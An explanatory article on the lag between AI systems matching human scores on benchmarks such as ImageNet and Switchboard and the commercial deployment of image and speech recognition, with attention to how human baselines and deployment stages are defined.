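# The time lag between AI matching humans on benchmarks and commercial deployment

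## Human parity, deployment and the time between them

In artificial intelligence (AI), human parity means that a system scores as well as people on a test. Since 2015, when systems first passed a human score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers have announced parity in speech recognition, medical image reading, translation, reading comprehension and several kinds of professional work. Deployment covers a company's first sale of the ability, its spread among potential users and, in some cases, its takeover of paid work. Deployment has sometimes trailed parity by many years. In other cases, companies were selling products before any test showed that the software equalled people.

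### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as photographs to label or questions to answer, with a scoring rule. The rule turns a system's answers into a number, such as the percentage correct, which researchers use to compare systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to the 1960s, when buyers compared computer hardware by running the same programs on each machine. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted a similar method, with shared data and a neutral referee. They could then check an idea within the hour, whereas they had previously reported results about twice a year.

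The human baseline is people's score on a benchmark. A parity claim is a published statement that a system equals or beats the human baseline on a named benchmark. Such a claim depends on the people tested as much as on the system, and researchers have chosen and tested them in very different ways.

SWAG, a benchmark of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, shows that parity can depend on which human score is used. Each question describes the start of a scene and offers four ways it might continue. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) reports human scores on 100 of the questions. A single crowdworker, someone who does small paid tasks online, got 82.8% right, and an "expert", the paper's first author, got 85.0%. A majority vote of five crowdworkers got 88%. Two months later, *BERT* (2018) reported a score of 86.3% for Google's language model BERT. The model had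 reached parity with the single crowdworker and the expert, but not with the five-person vote.

A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters because their errors partly cancel out. If five workers were each right with probability p = 0.828 and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least three were right would be p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)², or about 96%. The actual vote scored only 88%, so the workers must have tended to miss the same questions. Even so, the vote is a harder standard than most employees face, since few firms pay five people to answer the same question and then take the majority answer. The sample was also only 100 questions, which gives a score of 85% a margin of error of about seven points either way, too wide to separate the expert, the vote and BERT with confidence.

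The human baseline also depends on the expertise and training of the people tested. GLUE is a suite of nine tests of English language understanding. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers 20 practice examples for each test, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 items. On the test of whether a sentence is grammatical, the crowdworkers scored 66.4 on a correlation scale with a maximum of 100. Linguistics PhD students, also voting in fives, had scored 71.3 in earlier work. A system that scored 69 would therefore be above the crowdworker baseline but below the student one.

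The same experiment showed how much a system can gain from training on far more examples than people see. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, BERT comfortably beat the crowdworkers after training on 364,000 labelled examples. When Nangia and Bowman retrained it on 1,000, it scored below the crowdworkers. The researchers called their human scores a conservative estimate, which seems right.

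*SuperGLUE* (2019), which introduced a harder successor to GLUE, also used a vote of five trained crowdworkers for the human scores its creators collected themselves. For some of its other tests, they reused scores from earlier papers, whose methods differed. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found that one of these scores was an average of individual results, while others came from votes. Where reported, participants' hourly pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75. On one test, people had answered about 3% of the items the systems had to answer. Declerck and colleagues concluded that claims of superhuman language understanding lacked good grounds, and added that the same evidence could not show that people were better.

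On benchmarks that pose questions about pictures, whether a model matches humans can depend on how the human participants viewed the pictures. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports on such benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human baseline. The team then ran its own tests on 960 questions. When participants saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 66.9% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and only 6 beat the second. Kang and colleagues recommend the untimed condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take these tests. They warn against treating it as a ceiling, since participants could not zoom in and may have been unable to see fine detail in large pictures.

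A human baseline can also be well short of perfect. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports a human baseline of 72.35% on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. A system that matched that score would still fail more than a quarter of the time, which customers might not tolerate in software that runs unattended.

### Three deployment stages, three lags

"Deployment" is as loose a word as "human". Three stages are worth separating:

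- **First product:** the first offer of the ability to paying or public users. The system on sale need not be the one that later reaches parity.
- **Routine use:** use by a large share of the people or firms that could use the ability. "Large" is vague, so a date for routine use means little without the share.
- **Substitution:** the system does work that people were paid to do, without a person redoing it.

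The lag is the date of a stated deployment stage minus the date of the parity claim, so one parity claim has three lags, one for each stage. In an invented example, software that reads handwritten delivery forms goes on sale in June 2017. Researchers publish a parity claim in June 2019. By June 2023 half of all warehouses use the software, but in December 2026 clerks still retype every form as a precaution.

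| Stage | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First product | June 2017 | −2 years |
| Routine use (half of all warehouses) | June 2023 | 4 years |
| Substitution | Not reached by December 2026 | More than 7.5 years |

The first product has a negative lag because it was deployed before the parity claim. Software can be worth its price before it matches humans. A warehouse manager may save money with a cheap reader that makes more mistakes than a clerk, if someone catches the worst of them. Parity may also come late for reasons that have little to do with the product, such as the lack of a suitable benchmark or the use of an expert panel as the baseline. Negative intervals also occur in epidemiology. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that the time from one patient's first symptoms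 to those of the person they infect can fall below zero.

The warehouses have not yet reached the substitution stage, so only a minimum lag is known. That minimum will grow until the clerks stop retyping.

All of these numbers depend on the definitions. If routine use had meant use in a fifth of warehouses, the date of routine use might have been 2021 and the lag two years. A tougher human baseline, which the software met only in 2021, would also have cut the original four-year lag to two, even though warehouses' use of the software would have been the same.

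Medical research has long had trouble measuring similar delays. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that measured delays between research and patient benefit. Several well-known estimates agreed on 17 years, but they had measured different parts of the process. Few of the 23 papers were comparable. Some measured the delay up to a clinical guideline, others up to a drug's approval or a journal article, and only one up to use in practice.

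According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants took between one and four years from their release to become common among programmers, while AI health systems that match human diagnosticians in research often need three to five more years to come into wide use. Only the health figure measures the lag from human parity, because it starts at a research result. The coding figure starts at the product's release, so the two can't be directly compared as measures of how quickly each industry adopts AI.

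### Why completed cases give too short an answer

Averaging the lag over only the abilities that have been deployed underestimates the typical lag, because it leaves out those that are still undeployed. Suppose there are five abilities, each with a parity claim. Three reached routine use after two, three and four years, an average of three years. The other two are still not in routine use, one six years after its parity claim and the other nine. If both reached routine use tomorrow, the average for all five would be 4.8 years, and any further delay would raise it.

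Hospitals faced this problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they needed to know how long patients would occupy beds. In *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients*, Vekaria, Overton and colleagues (2021) used records from May 2020, when many patients were still in hospital, so the records gave only a minimum length of stay for them. Dropping these patients would have skewed the sample toward short stays, because recently admitted patients would have been included only if they had left quickly. The error can be large. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate of the mean time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction. This increased the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

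Statisticians deal with this by counting each open case for as long as they have observed it. At each date when cases complete, they multiply the share still waiting by (1 − d/n), where d is the number completing on that date and n is the number under observation and still waiting just before it. In the invented set of five, the share falls to 80% after two years, 60% after three and 40% after four. The estimated median time to routine use is therefore four years, compared with three among the completed cases alone. The share stays at 40% after year four, and the data don't show how long the remaining abilities will take.

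The calculation should also include negative lags, where an ability was already in routine use when AI reached parity. These cases lower the curve's starting point, and leaving them out would make the typical lag look too long.

The bias is harder to manage in AI than it was with hospital patients, for two reasons. First, Charniga and colleagues note that in a fast-growing epidemic, ignoring unfinished cases can understate the mean delay by up to half, because so many cases are recent. Parity claims may be similarly concentrated in the recent past, now that, as Stanford HAI reports, benchmarks meant to last for years are exhausted in months. Second, every hospital patient eventually leaves, but an AI ability may never reach substitution, in which case there is no lag to estimate however long the observer waits.

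### The two questions

The lag may have technical causes, such as errors that did not appear in the benchmark, or causes outside the software, such as regulation, training and cost. People who expect slow change expect the outside causes to persist. Others think that sufficiently capable systems could adapt to a workplace and overcome these obstacles themselves, in which case past lags would be a poor guide to future ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes both positions. Part of the disagreement is over what to measure, since those who expect slow change look for deep economic integration and consider user sign-ups misleading. Sign-ups can show that a product has users without showing that it has replaced human work.

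A claim of human parity should help a forecaster predict deployment if the benchmark resembles the job. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) says that a benchmark can stand for a practical use only if its task matches that use and its test data resemble what the system will handle in production. Many benchmarks are meant to measure something broader, such as "language understanding", and Raji and colleagues argue that no finite set of items can represent an ability that general. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 deployments in education, health care and software engineering and found that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. The cases were gathered to investigate this gap, so they cannot show how common it is.

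How well parity predicts a given stage of deployment depends on how similar the lags to that stage are across cases. If routine use reliably came three to five years after parity, a parity claim published in 2026 would point to routine use in 2029–2031, and parity would be a leading indicator, a measure that reliably changes before the thing being forecast. If lags range from minus two years to more than ten, the same claim narrows the date very little. Parity may also be more useful for forecasting some stages than others. It cannot predict the launch of a product that is already on sale, but it could still help predict when substitution will happen.

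## Image recognition after the 2015 ImageNet result

Companies offered image recognition to the public before any system matched people at it. The claim that a system had done so is based on the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest that started in 2010, and dates from February 2015. By then Google had been using similar software to search its users' photos for almost two years.

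### The contest and its human score

The organisers collected photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and from search engines. Each photograph has one label from a list of 1,000 classes, including "restaurant", "letter opener" and more than a hundred breeds of dog. Contestants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then ran them on 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers kept hidden.

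A system makes five guesses for each test photograph, and its top-5 error is the percentage of photographs for which none of the five matches the label. The extra guesses make up for each photograph having only one label. A photograph of a desk often shows a monitor and a keyboard too, and a system has no way to determine which of them the label names. The extra guesses also make some distinctions trivial. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) points out that the list of labels has five kinds of turtle, so a system that detects a turtle can name all five and guarantee a correct answer.

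The human score comes from an experiment in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues. They built a web page that listed all 1,000 classes, with 13 example photographs beside each, and had annotators pick five classes for every test photograph. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which classes existed, so the team relied on two annotators who had practised, A1 and A2. A1 practised on 500 photographs, labelled 1,500 and had a top-5 error of 5.1%. A2 practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. Each photograph took about a minute, so A1 spent about 25 hours labelling the 1,500.

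Later papers used A1's error of 5.1% as the human score. If they had used A2's, AI would have reached parity in 2013, when the best system in the contest had an error of about 11%. Counting an answer as correct if either annotator was right would have set a much harder target. On the 204 photographs that both labelled, the human error would have been 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet, the Google system that won the 2014 contest.

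People and software also failed on different pictures. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, which caused none of A1's errors. More than a third of A1's errors involved confusing similar classes, such as breeds of dog, and another quarter came from overlooking a class on the list. Much of the human error was therefore due to unfamiliarity with ImageNet's categories.

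### The February 2015 claim

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, the first published score below 5.1%. The team, at Microsoft Research, used convolutional neural networks, programs that learn visual patterns from examples by passing each picture through many layers of simple units. A common type of unit passes on a positive input y unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The Microsoft units instead multiplied negative inputs by a factor a, which the network learned during training:

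f(y) = y if y > 0, and f(y) = ay otherwise.

"Delving Deep into Rectifiers" also worked out how large a network's random starting weights should be for signals to pass through many layers without fading or blowing up. The paper's best single network had an error rate of 5.71%, still higher than that of the human annotator A1, and only a combination of six networks got below A1's rate.

The difference was 0.16 percentage points, or two to three of A1's 1,500 photographs. A sample of that size gives A1's score a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so the result is good evidence that the system matched one well-practised person but no evidence that it was better.

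Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that people recognise easily. Their system could identify a coucal, which most people would just call a bird, but it missed 49% of the letter openers and 36% of the restaurants, even with five guesses per image.

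### Retests and new labels

A score can rise because systems get better at a task, or because researchers have tuned them to one set of test items. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these causes in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding the test. They took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the originals, and paid crowdworkers to check them under the original instructions. Systems' first guesses were roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. The best system's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. When it was allowed five guesses, its error rate rose from about 4% to 10%, about twice that of the human annotator A1 on the original photographs.

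The newest systems lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, which suggests that tuning to the old test did not cause the drop. If it had, the newest systems should have lost the most, because their designers had had years of practice on that test. Across all the systems, accuracy on the new test was close to 1.11 times accuracy on the old test, minus 20.2 points, so a system that scored 60% on the old test would lose 13.6 points and one that scored 80% would lose 11.4. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and found that they could restore the old scores by keeping only the easiest ones. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it is later used on. It arose even though the researchers had tried to copy the original procedure exactly.

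Part of the drop came from the labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that ImageNet's original annotators saw one proposed label and answered only whether the photograph contained such an object. When the team had people relabel 10,000 of the photographs, more than a fifth contained objects from two or more classes. In nearly a third of those, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. Systems scored over 10 points lower on photographs with several objects, but the gap nearly disappeared when the team accepted any object in the picture as a correct answer. According to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), the rebuilt test contains more such photographs than the original, which accounts for a substantial part of the lost accuracy.

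The labels could also inflate systems' scores. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) examined photographs labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that picked at random among the correct answers would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two leading systems matched it 71% of the time, so they must have learned which object ImageNet's labels tended to name, which raises a benchmark score but does not help anyone search for a photograph.

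Shankar and colleagues dealt with both problems by reviewing labels for about 40,000 photographs from the two tests and accepting every valid answer. Five of the researchers then trained for about two months and spent 28 days labelling 2,000 photographs, using a 400-page guide to the classes. Systems still lost 5 to 8 points on the rebuilt test, while each person's score changed by a point or less. Better labels explained a good part of the drop that Recht and colleagues found, but the systems still had a real weakness.

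The five people also set a stronger human baseline, scoring between 91.9% and 97.3% on the original photographs, 3 to 9 points better than the systems of early 2015. Only the latest systems of 2020 matched the best of the five. By this standard, parity came five years after He and colleagues announced it. The standard is demanding, since hardly anyone who uses photo search could tell 118 dog breeds apart, but it is fairer to people than a comparison in which they lose points for not knowing the list of categories.

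Two years later, systems had passed the best of the five. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one large model had made on 20,000 photographs. They judged 298 of them to be correct, unclear or the fault of the label. One "mistake" was to call a piece of unbaked dough a bagel. With the corrected labels, the team compared two models with the best human labeller on the 1,000 original photographs from the 2020 experiment:

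| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best human | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

The models won overall because they were better at telling species and breeds apart. The person still did better on objects, but the sample had one photograph for each of the 590 object classes, and the lead over Greedy Soups was only about one photograph. The kind of mistake matters more than that gap. Vasudevan and colleagues rated 36% to 41% of the models' remaining errors as "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. They collected 68 photographs on which most of the four models they tried made major errors. The best of several newer models got 42 of them right.

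### Photo search and later products

On 23 May 2013 Google (2013) announced that people could search their own photographs on Google+, its social network, using software that recognised what was in them. According to *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013), the work followed a University of Toronto team's win in the October 2012 ImageNet contest with a convolutional network. Google trained similar networks and found that they had twice the average precision of the other methods it had tried. It acquired the rights and launched the search a little over six months after it started working from the academic research.

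The Toronto system had a top-5 error of about 15%, three times A1's score. Rosenberg wrote that the average toddler understood photographs better than the most powerful computers did. The product could work at that error rate because Google chose which classes it had to recognise. The engineers started with about 2,000 classes that people commonly label in photographs, and launched with the 1,100 that the network recognised most precisely. A search that missed some of a user's beach photographs still saved the user from labelling every one by hand. On ImageNet, systems are scored on every photograph in every class, so developers can't leave out the classes their system recognises poorly.

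The network was also subject to a distribution shift. Google had trained it on pictures from the web, where a flower usually fills the frame, but ran it on casual snapshots that showed many other things too. Rosenberg reported that it worked well on the snapshots but gave no figures. Users could at least understand its mistakes, such as taking a donkey for a dog.

Other products launched both before and after the parity claim. Pinterest, a site where people collect pictures, started its first visual recommendation service in 2014 (Zhai, Kislyuk and colleagues, 2017, *Visual Discovery at Pinterest*). After the 2014 ImageNet contest, Pocket-lint reported that Google called the progress "directly transferable" to products such as photo search and self-driving cars. Google Photos, which Sabharwal (2015) introduced in *Picture this*, let users find people, places and things without labelling anything.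 Cloud services then sold image recognition to other firms, which could send in pictures and get labels back without building their own systems.

| Product | Launch | Lag from the February 2015 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Photo search on Google+ | May 2013 | −1.7 years |
| Google Photos | May 2015 | 0.3 years |
| Google Cloud Vision (limited preview) | December 2015 | 0.8 years |
| Facebook's photo descriptions for blind users | April 2016 | 1.2 years |
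| Amazon Rekognition (cloud service) | November 2016 | 1.8 years |
| Pinterest Lens (test version) | February 2017 | 2 years |
| Google Lens | 2017 | 2 to 3 years |

The lag to the first product is thus about minus 20 months, meaning the product came before AI matched humans on the benchmark. Against the stronger 2020 baseline, the lag would be about minus seven years. Neither figure is much use for judging how fast Google worked. That is better measured from the 2012 contest, when error fell far enough to make photo search worthwhile. The product followed about seven months later.

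Facebook's photo descriptions for blind users show why a product might come after parity and still do less than the benchmark system. The service took ten months to develop and launched on 5 April 2016, as Zillman (2016) reported in *Facebook Just Launched AI-Powered Technology That Reads Photos to the Blind*. Facebook's engineers limited it to about 100 concepts, a tenth as many as on ImageNet's list. They required a precision of at least 0.8 for each concept, meaning that the object had to be present at least four out of five times the software named it. Even then, every description began with "Image may contain". People searching for photos can easily skip a wrong label, but a blind user may act on one, perhaps by congratulating a friend on a baby who isn't in the picture. The service found at least one concept in just over half of the photographs on Facebook.

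Routine use took longer. Google reported that Google Photos had more than a billion monthly users by the time of its 2020 redesign, which was about a fifth of everyone online. That puts the lag at five years or a little more, but the count includes people who only store pictures and never search them. Google Lens gives a cleaner measure, because people use it to search by pointing a phone camera at something. AR Insider's *Google Lens Reaches 10 Billion Monthly Searches* (2023) reports that monthly searches grew from 3 billion in June 2021 to 10 billion in early 2023. Blair and Sexton (2025), in *Use Lens to search your screen while you browse on iOS*, put the figure above 20 billion. In the same year, Google's *AI in Search* reported more than 1.5 billion Lens users, and Rose La Prairie, a product manager at the company, specifies that this is a monthly count. That is about a quarter of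 the world's internet users, making an average of about 13 searches each a month. If a quarter counts as routine use, the lag was about ten years.

There is no single lag between the ImageNet claim and the substitution of AI for human labour. Substitution is hard to date because these products mostly did work that nobody had been paid for. People had labelled their own photographs or, more often, left them unlabelled, and blind users had relied on friends and volunteers for descriptions. In paid work such as factory inspection or reading medical scans, the images and the consequences of an error are different, and a firm must also recover the expense of automating the task.

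### Face recognition

Products preceded human-level scores in face recognition as well. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a benchmark of about 13,000 news photographs of well-known people. In its standard test, a system decides whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs shows the same person. In 2014 *DeepFace* reported that Facebook's system was right 97.35% of the time, against a human score of 97.53%, a difference of about 11 pairs. In February 2015 He and colleagues listed faces among the things that neural networks recognised at least as well as people.

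The human score again depended on the set-up. It came from a 2009 experiment in which crowdworkers compared tightly cropped faces. When they saw the whole photograph, including hair, clothes and background, they scored 99.20%. Google's FaceNet exceeded that score too in 2015, with 99.63%.

Android phones had offered face unlocking since 2011, more than two years before DeepFace, but a printed photograph of the owner could fool the early version. Apple's Face ID went on sale with the iPhone X in November 2017, more than three years after DeepFace. It projects a pattern of infrared dots to measure the shape of the face, so a flat picture can't fool it. Labeled Faces in the Wild doesn't test whether a photograph can fool a system, so scores on it could not show when face unlocking would be secure enough for payments.

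Border checks used face recognition even earlier. Australia opened its SmartGate passport gates in 2007, seven years before DeepFace. The gates' task was easier than the benchmark, because travellers stand still, face the camera and want to match a posed passport photograph. Wide use came much later in some countries. US Customs and Border Protection announced in June 2022, eight years after DeepFace, that it had extended face comparison to arrivals at all the country's international airports. Automated gates replace officers for one task, comparing the traveller's face with the passport, but officers still supervise the gates and deal with the travellers they reject.

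Companies can also withdraw systems they have already deployed. In November 2021 Facebook, whose researchers had built DeepFace, shut down the system that recognised people in users' photographs and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. The software had become more accurate by then, but Facebook cited public concern and unclear regulation.

### Image recognition in 2026

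By 2026 companies had largely incorporated image recognition into search engines and general AI assistants. For years, visual search handled one item at a time, much as ImageNet allowed one label per photograph. *Ask a Techspert* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026) describes an update that lets Google pick out several objects in a picture and search for all of them. The update applies to Lens and to Circle to Search, a similar tool for whatever is on a phone's screen.

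People can also ask an assistant about what their camera shows. Google's *AI Mode U.S. Insights* reports that more than one in six US queries in AI Mode, its conversational search, use something other than text, and that queries with images have grown by over 40% a month since launch. Google's Gemini assistant passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to the company's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). One in five conversations in Gemini Live, the assistant's spoken mode, involve a live camera feed or a shared screen. These are Google's own counts of use, and they don't measure how often the answers are right.

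The benchmarks have also moved from naming an object to answering questions about a whole scene. Kang and colleagues found that people still do comparatively well on these questions when they have unlimited time to look. As with photo search in 2013, hundreds of millions of people are using AI for this task before it can easily beat the best available human baseline.

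## Conversational speech recognition after the 2016 parity claim

As with photo search, the public had speech recognition before any system matched people on a benchmark. Early users mostly spoke short searches and commands to a machine. Microsoft's October 2016 parity claim concerned telephone conversations between people, which are much harder to transcribe. Most products that need to transcribe conversations, such as meeting transcripts and automatic notes of medical visits, came after the claim.

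### Word error rate

Researchers score transcripts by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words actually spoken:

word error rate = (wrong + missing + added) / spoken

Suppose a caller says "we can meet you at ten on Friday" and the software writes "we can't meet at ten on a Friday". The transcript has one wrong word ("can't"), one missing word ("you") and one added word ("a"). That makes three errors in eight words, or a word error rate of 37.5%. All three count the same, although only the first reverses the meaning. The rate can exceed 100%. McGuire (2025) explains in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* that a system writing two wrong words for every word spoken scores 200%.

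Software matched people on read speech first. McGuire reports that in 2015 the Deep Speech 2 system made 3.6% errors on one set of newspaper articles read aloud, while crowdworkers made 5.0%. Telephone conversation took longer because people hesitate, interrupt each other and correct themselves. The standard test was Switchboard, a collection of calls from the 1990s. According to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), the error rate on these calls fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 and 8.0% in 2015.

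### How Microsoft and IBM measured people

For years researchers gave the human error rate on Switchboard as 4%. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) could trace this figure only to a "personal communication". They then measured the human error rate themselves, on two sets of calls from a 2000 evaluation by the US standards agency NIST. The Switchboard calls are between strangers discussing an assigned topic, while the CallHome calls are between friends and relatives talking about whatever they like.

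Microsoft sent recordings to a transcription company every week. One worker typed each transcript from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it. One week the researchers included the test calls without flagging them. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system. (The October announcement gave 5.9% for the system on Switchboard; the 5.8% figure comes from a revised version of the paper.) This human baseline measures ordinary paid work, which is a sensible standard for a firm choosing between software and a transcription company, but it is a weaker measure of how accurate people can be when they take extra care.

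IBM tested Microsoft's 2016 parity claim in its March 2017 reply, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three experienced transcribers worked through the same calls, listening to each several times, and a fourth checked the results. The best transcriber did much better than Microsoft's vendor, especially on CallHome.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
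|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's 2016 system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's weakest transcriber, before checking | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| IBM's 2017 system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

Two of the Microsoft researchers responded in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017). They pointed out that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, that IBM had picked them for their past work, and that it had reported whichever of the three scored best on the test. These are fair objections to the 5.1% figure, but they don't explain the CallHome result, where even IBM's weakest transcriber, with nobody checking the work, beat both companies' systems. Context is a more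 likely explanation. IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard short fragments of one speaker at a time and left out many more words. Microsoft's system worked from the same fragments, so the comparison was even-handed, but a person paid to transcribe a family phone call would normally hear both sides of it.

Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the systems' training data, some in as many as eight conversations, so a system could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by comparing their system's error rate on the four new speakers, 7.5%, with its error rate on the rest, 5.9%. The human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the voices, showed almost the same difference, 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four new speakers were apparently just harder to understand. Four people are too few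 to rule out some benefit from the overlap, but the check makes it unlikely that familiar voices produced the whole result.

In August 2017 Microsoft reached a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching IBM's best transcriber. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes the new system, which combined the output of several neural networks. The choice between the two human baselines therefore changes the date of parity on Switchboard by only ten months. Microsoft's announcement gave no CallHome score. The 2016 parity claim fails on CallHome if IBM's transcribers are the standard.

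Stolcke and Droppo also compared the mistakes that people and software made. Both mostly got the same short words wrong, such as "I", "it" and "and", and they tended to have trouble with the same speakers. The main exception was that the software often wrote "uh-huh" when the speaker had said "uh". People rarely confuse these, probably because "uh" means that the speaker wants to go on talking, while "uh-huh" invites the other person to continue. At a conference in 2017, the researchers showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which was the human one. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, hardly better than guessing.

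### Commercial systems on the same test

Microsoft and IBM tested research systems in 2016 and 2017. In early 2022, Faria, Janin and colleagues ran the Switchboard calls through services that anyone could buy, including four that employ human transcribers (*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, 2022). They gave the software whole five-minute recordings, whereas research systems usually receive speech already cut into segments.

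The team also found that much of the measured error came from the test. A linguist corrected the official transcripts, and the researchers changed scoring rules that penalised harmless differences, such as how a system handles "uh-huh". These changes alone cut the measured error rate of Microsoft's commercial service from 8.6% to 4.5%.

| Service | Word error rate | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|
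| IBM (an older model) | 9.7% | 4.0 cents |
| Google | 6.4% | 7.2 cents |
| Amazon | 5.0% | 4.8 cents |
| Microsoft | 4.5% | 3.3 cents |
| Rev (people) | 4.8% | $1.25 |
| TranscribeMe (people, word for word) | 4.3% | $2.75 |
| TranscribeMe (people, first draft) | 13.0% | $0.79 |

By this measure, a commercial product had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard by early 2022, a little over five years after Microsoft's parity claim. It may have happened earlier, since nobody had run this comparison before. About 97% of the words the transcribers wrote were correct, slightly more than the 96% for Microsoft's service, and their errors were mainly omitted words. A research system from IBM had the lowest error rate, at 2.3%.

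Under the original scoring, Microsoft's 2022 service had a higher word error rate than the company's 2017 research system (8.6% against 5.1%). The comparison is rough because the research system received audio already cut into segments and its designers had tuned it to the official scoring rules. For instance, they deleted every "uh" from its output because hesitations could only count against it. Still, a customer in 2017 could not have bought a service with the accuracy Microsoft reported.

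### Voice search and assistants

Google offered voice search on phones from 2008, eight years before the parity claim. Apple put its assistant Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon began selling the Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, in November 2014. Google followed in 2016 with its own assistant and home speaker, which it announced in May, five months before the claim (Pichai 2016, *I/O*).

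Voice search was already common by then. Search Engine Watch's *The continuing rise of voice search* (2016) reports that Pichai said one in five searches in Google's Android app was by voice. Search Engine Land's *Google says 20 percent of mobile queries are voice searches* cites a higher figure from Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, who said in 2010 that 25% of Android searches in the United States were by voice. The figures cover different groups of users, so they don't show that voice search declined. If a fifth of searches counts as routine use, routine use came before parity, possibly by six years. However, a few enthusiasts may account for many of these searches, so the figures don't show what share of people used voice search.

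These products could come early because people speak differently to machines, so voice search didn't need the conversational speech recognition that the Switchboard benchmark measured. Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) observe in *WER we are and WER we think we are* that people simplify what they say to a device, using short, grammatical requests. In one experiment, software could tell from the sound alone, with 81% accuracy, whether a person was addressing a machine or another human. A user who asks for the weather also sees at once whether the request worked and can repeat it if it didn't.

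Later figures show wide use but count different things. Google said in January 2020 that 500 million people used its assistant each month, about a tenth of all internet users. Amazon said in February 2025 that 600 million devices had its assistant, Alexa, though many homes have several.

### Transcripts, captions, medical notes and orders

Products that transcribe people talking to each other mostly appeared between one and four years after the claim. YouTube's automatic captions are an exception.

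| Product | Launch | Lag from the October 2016 claim |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube automatic captions for recorded videos | November 2009 | −6.9 years |
| Microsoft Presentation Translator (live subtitles for talks) | By August 2017 | At most 0.8 years |
| Otter (meeting transcripts) | February 2018 | 1.3 years |
| Domino's Pizza phone ordering (trial) | 2018 | About 1.5 years |
| Google Live Caption (captions for any sound on a phone) | October 2019 | 3 years |
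| Nuance DAX (notes from medical visits) | February 2020 | 3.3 years |

YouTube's captions were often bad enough to be funny, and Built In mentions a parody series, "Caption Fail," that used them. The captions were still worth offering because most videos would otherwise have had none. Meeting transcripts and medical records have to be more accurate because people may rely on them later.

Doctors had dictated notes to software for years before Nuance DAX, but in dictation, as in voice search, one person speaks clearly to a machine. DAX records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a draft note, which requires more than accurate transcription. At first Nuance employed people to review the drafts before doctors saw them. In September 2023, after language models had become good enough to write the drafts, it released a version that sends them straight to the doctor.

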